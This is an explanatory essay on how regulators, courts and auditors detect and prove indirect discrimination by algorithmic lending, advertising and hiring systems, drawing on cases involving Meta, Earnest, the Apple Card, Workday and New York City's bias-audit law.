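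Suppose a lender deducts points from applicants whose college has produced many loan defaulters. It receives 1,000 applications from Black people and 1,000 from white people:

| | With the college input | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Black applicants approved | 450 | 540 |
| White applicants approved | 600 | 600 |
| Selection-rate ratio | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Approved borrowers who default | 5.0% | 5.1% |

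The ratio of 0.75 establishes the disparity. The lender replies, correctly, that the college input helps predict defaults. But the alternative in the right-hand column avoids defaults almost as well with much less disparity, so the lender would struggle to defend the original model.

No one could have calculated the 0.75 from an explanation of one refusal, because that figure also depends on the decisions on other applicants. Such an explanation could support the lender's defence by showing that the model relied on inputs with a business purpose, though the lender would also need repayment records to prove that those inputs predict repayment. Explanations are most useful in the search for an alternative, where averaging SHAP values by group could identify the college input as the one to remove. Someone would still have to retrain the model and count approvals again, since other inputs might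 carry the same information.

In the United States, explanations could also help plaintiffs meet the requirement to identify a particular practice. But Title VII lets a plaintiff challenge a decision process as a whole if its elements can't be separated for analysis, so a plaintiff may be able to challenge an opaque model without knowing which input caused the gap between groups.

In Europe, a lack of transparency can count against the defendant. In *Danfoss* (1989), the Court of Justice held that if employees could not understand a pay system, and a woman showed that women earned less on average across a relatively large number of employees, the employer had to prove that the system did not discriminate. In *Meister* (2012), the Court held that a rejected job applicant had no right to see who had been hired and why, but that an employer's refusal to disclose anything could help establish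 a presumption of discrimination.

### Facebook's job adverts

The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights followed this logic when it ruled on Facebook's job adverts on 18 February 2025. Global Witness and the women's rights group Bureau Clara Wichmann had complained after Global Witness placed its own adverts and found that their audiences were skewed. The complaint cited receptionist adverts, which Facebook showed to women 97% of the time, according to Prakken d'Oliveira's *Global Witness and Bureau Clara Wichmann file discrimination complaint against Meta*. Across several countries, men made up 90.9% of the audience for stereotypically male jobs and women 78.6% for stereotypically female ones, according to MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model*.

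The Institute accepted that this research created a presumption of indirect discrimination and found that Facebook's owner, Meta, had failed to rebut it, according to *The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights rules* by Prakken d'Oliveira, the complainants' lawyers. MediaLaws reports that Meta acknowledged that data on gender can be part of the algorithm but did not refute the claim that this could promote stereotyping. The Institute did not have to establish how much weight the algorithm gave to gender, because the outside test was enough to make Meta responsible for explaining the skew.

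The Institute also held that Meta has a duty to monitor its algorithm for stereotyping and to counteract any it finds. Dotto reported in *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules* that Meta should have done so already. Meta could monitor the algorithm by counting who sees each advert, without explaining any individual decision.

France's equality body, the Défenseur des Droits, reached the same conclusion on 10 October 2025. The complaint came from two French women's organisations and again relied on Global Witness's tests, according to HCAMag's *Regulator rules that Facebook's job ads algorithm is discriminatory*. The Défenseur recommended that Meta make its job adverts non-discriminatory and gave it three months to report on what it had done. Meta disagreed with the decision and said it was assessing its options, according to NDTV's *Meta rejects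 French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm*. These decisions show that outsiders can prove indirect discrimination from a system's outputs, but the proof may not lead to changes in the system because neither body can impose a binding order.

An earlier case did require Meta to change how it delivers adverts. The US Justice Department sued the company over skewed delivery of housing adverts, and Meta settled in 2022. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes the remedy, a system that compares each advert's actual audience with the audience eligible to see it. If men are over-represented, the system adjusts its bids to slow delivery to men or speed up delivery to women. Meta pledged to use the system for job and credit adverts too.

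The system does not explicitly use demographic attributes when it makes a bid, but its overall effect should be much the same as if it did. An explanation of a single bid might therefore show no role for gender, even if the system was correcting a gender gap.

### Earnest's student loans

The clearest example of an input that allegedly caused indirect bias comes from Earnest, a private student lender. In July 2025, the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office announced a settlement with the company (*AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). Earnest denies the allegations, and no court has ruled on them.

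Until September 2017, Earnest's model for refinancing student loans gave each applicant points based partly on their college's Cohort Default Rate, a US government figure for how often a college's former students default. The *Assurance of Discontinuance*, the settlement document from the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, alleges that this made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely than white applicants to be penalised. It gives no figures for the gap.

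The model was a scorecard whose variables and weights people had chosen by hand. Anyone at Earnest who had the scorecard could have seen that it used the default rate. But the state alleged that Earnest never tested its models for disparate impact or checked what particular inputs contributed to it. A readable model made the suspicious input easy to find, but someone still had to compare that input's effects by race.

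The explanations Earnest sent applicants may have made the input harder to notice. When staff refused a loan manually, they picked up to three reasons from a drop-down menu. Some versions of the menu lacked educational inputs that the models used, such as the default rate, so staff chose another reason. An applicant who lost points because of her college could have received a letter that gave a different reason. Earnest later used a model to generate reasons automatically, but that model sometimes failed to produce a specific one. An employee then had to work out why the loan had been refused, without any insight into how the lending model had produced that result.

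The state also objected to a more direct rule. Until June 2023, Earnest automatically refused applicants who were neither citizens nor permanent residents (green card holders). The state alleged that this created a risk of unequal outcomes by national origin. It could make that argument from the rule itself, without explaining a complex model.

Earnest agreed to stop using the default rate and a college's rank as inputs. It must test its lending models every year for unlawful disparities, and keep each application's inputs, prediction and outcome. For each loan it grants, it must also record the price and whether the borrower repaid. The state can request the raw data on Massachusetts consumers. These terms would let a regulator repeat the company's tests instead of relying on its summary.

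In its section on refusal notices, the settlement also requires methods to ensure that Earnest uses interpretable models and that each reason it gives for a refusal can be validated. The fair-lending tests are a separate obligation, which Earnest could not meet by sending accurate notices.

### The Apple Card inquiry

A New York regulator examined suspected bias and found no violation. A technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter in November 2019 that Apple's new credit card had given him 20 times his wife's credit limit, although they filed joint tax returns. Apple's co-founder reported a similar difference between his limit and his wife's. Goldman Sachs, the bank that issued the card, raised both women's limits within days.

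The New York State Department of Financial Services analysed data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants for the Apple Card, from the card's launch until the complaints. It used regression, which estimates how outcomes differ between groups while holding other characteristics equal. Its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) concluded that women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes, and found no evidence of intentional discrimination or unlawful disparate impact.

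The department also asked the bank to explain its decisions about each person who had complained. In every case, the bank could name the factors behind its decision, such as debt, income or missed payments. Some couples had assumed that shared finances entitled them to equal terms, but one spouse might have had a mortgage and several credit cards while the other had a single card.

Those explanations helped to resolve individual complaints, but the evidence on indirect bias came from the regression. That evidence is limited because the result depends on which characteristics the regression holds equal. For the earlier lender, whose scores depend only on steady employment, women score 0.2 lower on average, but a regression that compares men and women with the same employment record finds no gap. That comparison is right if steady employment justifies a different score. If that justification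 is in dispute, holding employment equal assumes that it is valid. The New York State Department of Financial Services did not list the characteristics it held equal, and it acknowledged that lawful credit factors can reflect past discrimination.

The department was more critical of how the bank treated its customers. A customer service agent could not explain the entrepreneur's limit, and customers had to wait six months before appealing. The law required the bank to give reasons for refusing credit, but not for granting a low limit. The department thought better communication would have reduced the confusion. The bank dropped the waiting period, and the Apple Card website now describes the data behind its credit terms. These changes made decisions easier to question, but the finding of no violation did not depend on them.

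### Mobley v. Workday

In the most closely watched American case, the court has not yet ruled on whether there was bias. Derek Mobley says that companies using Workday's recruitment software rejected him for more than 100 jobs, and he and other applicants allege that its screening tools discriminate. Workday told HR Dive (2026) that its AI tools are not trained to use or even identify characteristics such as race, age or disability. If that is true, it rebuts a claim of direct bias, but the tools could still discriminate indirectly.

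Most rulings so far concern who can sue and whom they can sue. The court rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency but accepted that it could be an agent of the employers that use its system, according to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026). In May 2025, the court provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 and over to pursue age claims together. Mobley had to meet only a lenient standard for this, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). Workday had said that its system rejected about 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period, according to Labor and Employment Law Insights (2025).

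In March 2026, Judge Rita Lin ruled that job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age discrimination law. She dismissed one plaintiff's disability claim because it contained "no factual allegations" about how the software discriminated against people with physical disabilities, as HR Dive reported. An applicant has little chance of learning how the software does this before a lawsuit gives her access to evidence. The plaintiffs amended the claim to allege that the tools use career gaps and signs of medical leave as proxies for health conditions. The judge let the amended claim proceed in June, according to Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*. Workday had challenged only whether the plaintiffs were allowed to add the new allegations, not whether the allegations were detailed enough.

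The current dispute is about whether the applicants can sue as a group. In September 2026, the plaintiffs asked to bring a class action (BIN 1230, *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, 2026). On 10 November, Workday opposed this and asked the court to break up the age-discrimination group, which more than 15,000 people have joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the filings. Workday argues that the case combines three features built by two companies, trained on different data, and configured separately by each customer. It also says there is no evidence that its AI scored these applicants. The hearing is on 9 March 2027, according to Mills's *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (2026).

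Information about individual decisions could affect the outcome at this stage. To belong to the group bringing age claims against Workday, people must show that its AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened them. A right to learn what part an AI system played in a decision, like the one in Article 86 of the EU AI Act, could help them show this.

### New York City's bias audits

New York City tried to make hiring tools' results for different groups public without requiring a lawsuit. Since July 2023, its Local Law 144 has barred employers from using certain automated hiring and promotion tools unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit results and notify candidates before using such a tool.

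The auditor has to compare selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity, and then for combinations of the two. If a tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median. The impact ratio is this share divided by the highest group's share. Suppose a tool scores 500 people from each of four groups:

| | Above the median | Impact ratio |
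|---|---|---|
| White men | 60% | 1.00 |
| Black men | 50% | 0.83 |
| White women | 50% | 0.83 |
| Black women | 40% | 0.67 |

Comparing all men with all women gives selection rates of 55% and 45%, a ratio of 0.82. Comparing white with Black applicants gives the same ratio. Both ratios are above the four-fifths threshold, and only combining race and sex shows how badly Black women do.

The law does not require a tool to reach 0.8 or any other ratio. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.67 and keep using the tool, though a rejected applicant might cite the figure in a discrimination claim. The audit does not cover age or disability, two of the grounds in the Workday case. The median may also be a poor guide to actual decisions. If the employer interviews only the top 5%, groups that are equal at the median could still be very unequal among the people it interviews.

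Enforcement has been weak. Fines can reach $1,500 a day per violation, according to Mills, but the city relied mainly on complaints to find offenders. New York's state comptroller reported in December 2025 that the responsible city department had received only two complaints. When the comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, 75% did not reach the right place. The department had found one case of non-compliance among the 32 companies it reviewed, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

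Complaints are a poor way to enforce this law because an applicant may never learn that a tool scored her. The law also covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. When an employer publishes nothing, an outsider can't tell whether its tool is exempt or the employer is breaking the law.

### The federal retreat from disparate impact

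Statistical evidence of a disparity is useful only if someone can enforce the law against that disparity. In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which told federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules. That September, the EEOC moved to close pending complaints that relied on disparate impact alone. In November, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed removing disparate impact from Regulation B. In December, the Justice Department repealed its own disparate-impact regulations for organisations that receive federal funds.

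The Office of Legal Counsel's June 2026 opinion against the EEOC's guidelines also guides the executive branch, but it does not bind courts. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, and an executive order cannot repeal a statute. Private plaintiffs can still sue, as the applicants in the Workday case are doing, but private suits are slow and expensive. Mobley sued Workday in 2023, and in 2027 the court will still be deciding whether the applicants can proceed together.

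States can also act. Frost Brown Todd's *Disparate Impact Discrimination in AI Underwriting Alleged Against Student Loan Company* presents the Earnest settlement as part of a pattern of state enforcement while federal agencies scale back. Massachusetts relied partly on the federal credit law that the bureau now wants to read more narrowly. But it also alleged that using the default rate was unfair under state consumer law, which the bureau can't change. According to Mills, a Connecticut law in force since October 2026 bars employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims.

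If courts eventually limited US law to intentional discrimination, investigators would have more reason to look inside systems, because a gap in approval rates would no longer be enough. They would need evidence that someone had deliberately used race or sex, or a proxy for either. An explanation could show that a model used a postcode, but not why a developer had included it. Internal messages and design documents would be better evidence of the developer's reasons.

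### Who holds the evidence

An employer that buys a screening tool usually lacks the provider's training data and test results. The provider may not know how each employer configured the tool or whom it finally hired. Workday, for example, has argued that customers switch on and configure its features separately. A disparity could come from the model, an employer's settings or a recruiter's use of the ranking, and each party may lack some of the records needed to identify the cause. Duane Morris advises employers to seek audit rights in their contracts with providers and to check whether anyone regularly audits the outcomes.

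Records of race, disability or religion are often missing as well, partly because US lending rules and the GDPR restrict their collection. When analysts estimate race from names and addresses, their mistakes can hide a disparity. Suppose a lender approves 70% of one group and 50% of another group of the same size, a ratio of 0.71. If an analyst puts 20% of each group in the wrong one, regardless of the lender's decision, the measured rates become 66% and 54%. The ratio rises to 0.82, which passes the four-fifths rule even though the true ratio fails it.

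Auditors without official powers depend on what they can observe or persuade an organisation to share. Global Witness could buy adverts, but nobody outside an employer can easily submit thousands of realistic applications to a private screening tool. Fake applications also waste recruiters' time and may breach the provider's terms. Even when outsiders succeed, they usually can't discover which quantity a model was built to predict, and the choice of that quantity caused the bias in Obermeyer's hospital study.

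### The case for access, and the objections

Access to a system would help most once an auditor has found a gap. An auditor who has the model can change one input for thousands of people, as the journalists did in Rotterdam. If she also has the training data, she can build alternative models and test whether any reduces the gap without losing much accuracy. She may use SHAP or another interpretability method to choose which inputs to try first. An outsider with only a list of decisions can show that women do worse, but can't test whether the company had a fairer option.

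Companies object that access would expose trade secrets. The concern is reasonable, since someone who can query a scoring model often enough may be able to build a close copy. *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026), citing an earlier review of algorithmic discrimination cases, reports that European courts have disagreed about how to weigh trade secrets against transparency. The review found little litigation about discrimination itself. The Dun & Bradstreet ruling has since settled part of the argument in the EU by letting an authority or court see the secret material and decide what to disclose.

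Much of the conflict disappears if auditors receive only what they need. To calculate selection rates, they need the decisions and group labels but not the formula. For a paired test, they need to run the model, which they can do on the company's computers. A company could also run the auditor's tests itself, as Amsterdam did for the journalists, if an authority can inspect the records behind the results. Searching for a fairer alternative is harder without direct access to the model, because it usually means retraining it.

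Cost is a stronger objection for small organisations. A shop that hires ten people a year can't afford an independent audit, and would have too few results to reveal much. The hiring tool's provider could pay for one audit that combines many customers' data, as New York City's rules sometimes allow. But a problem at one employer with unusual settings or applicants might not show up in the combined data.

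Bank supervisors can demand records without a lawsuit, which makes discrimination cheaper to investigate. A unit of the New York State Department of Financial Services regularly examines all the state's chartered banks for unfair lending, so it could analyse the Apple Card data with its existing staff and methods. No US agency supervises providers of hiring software in this way.
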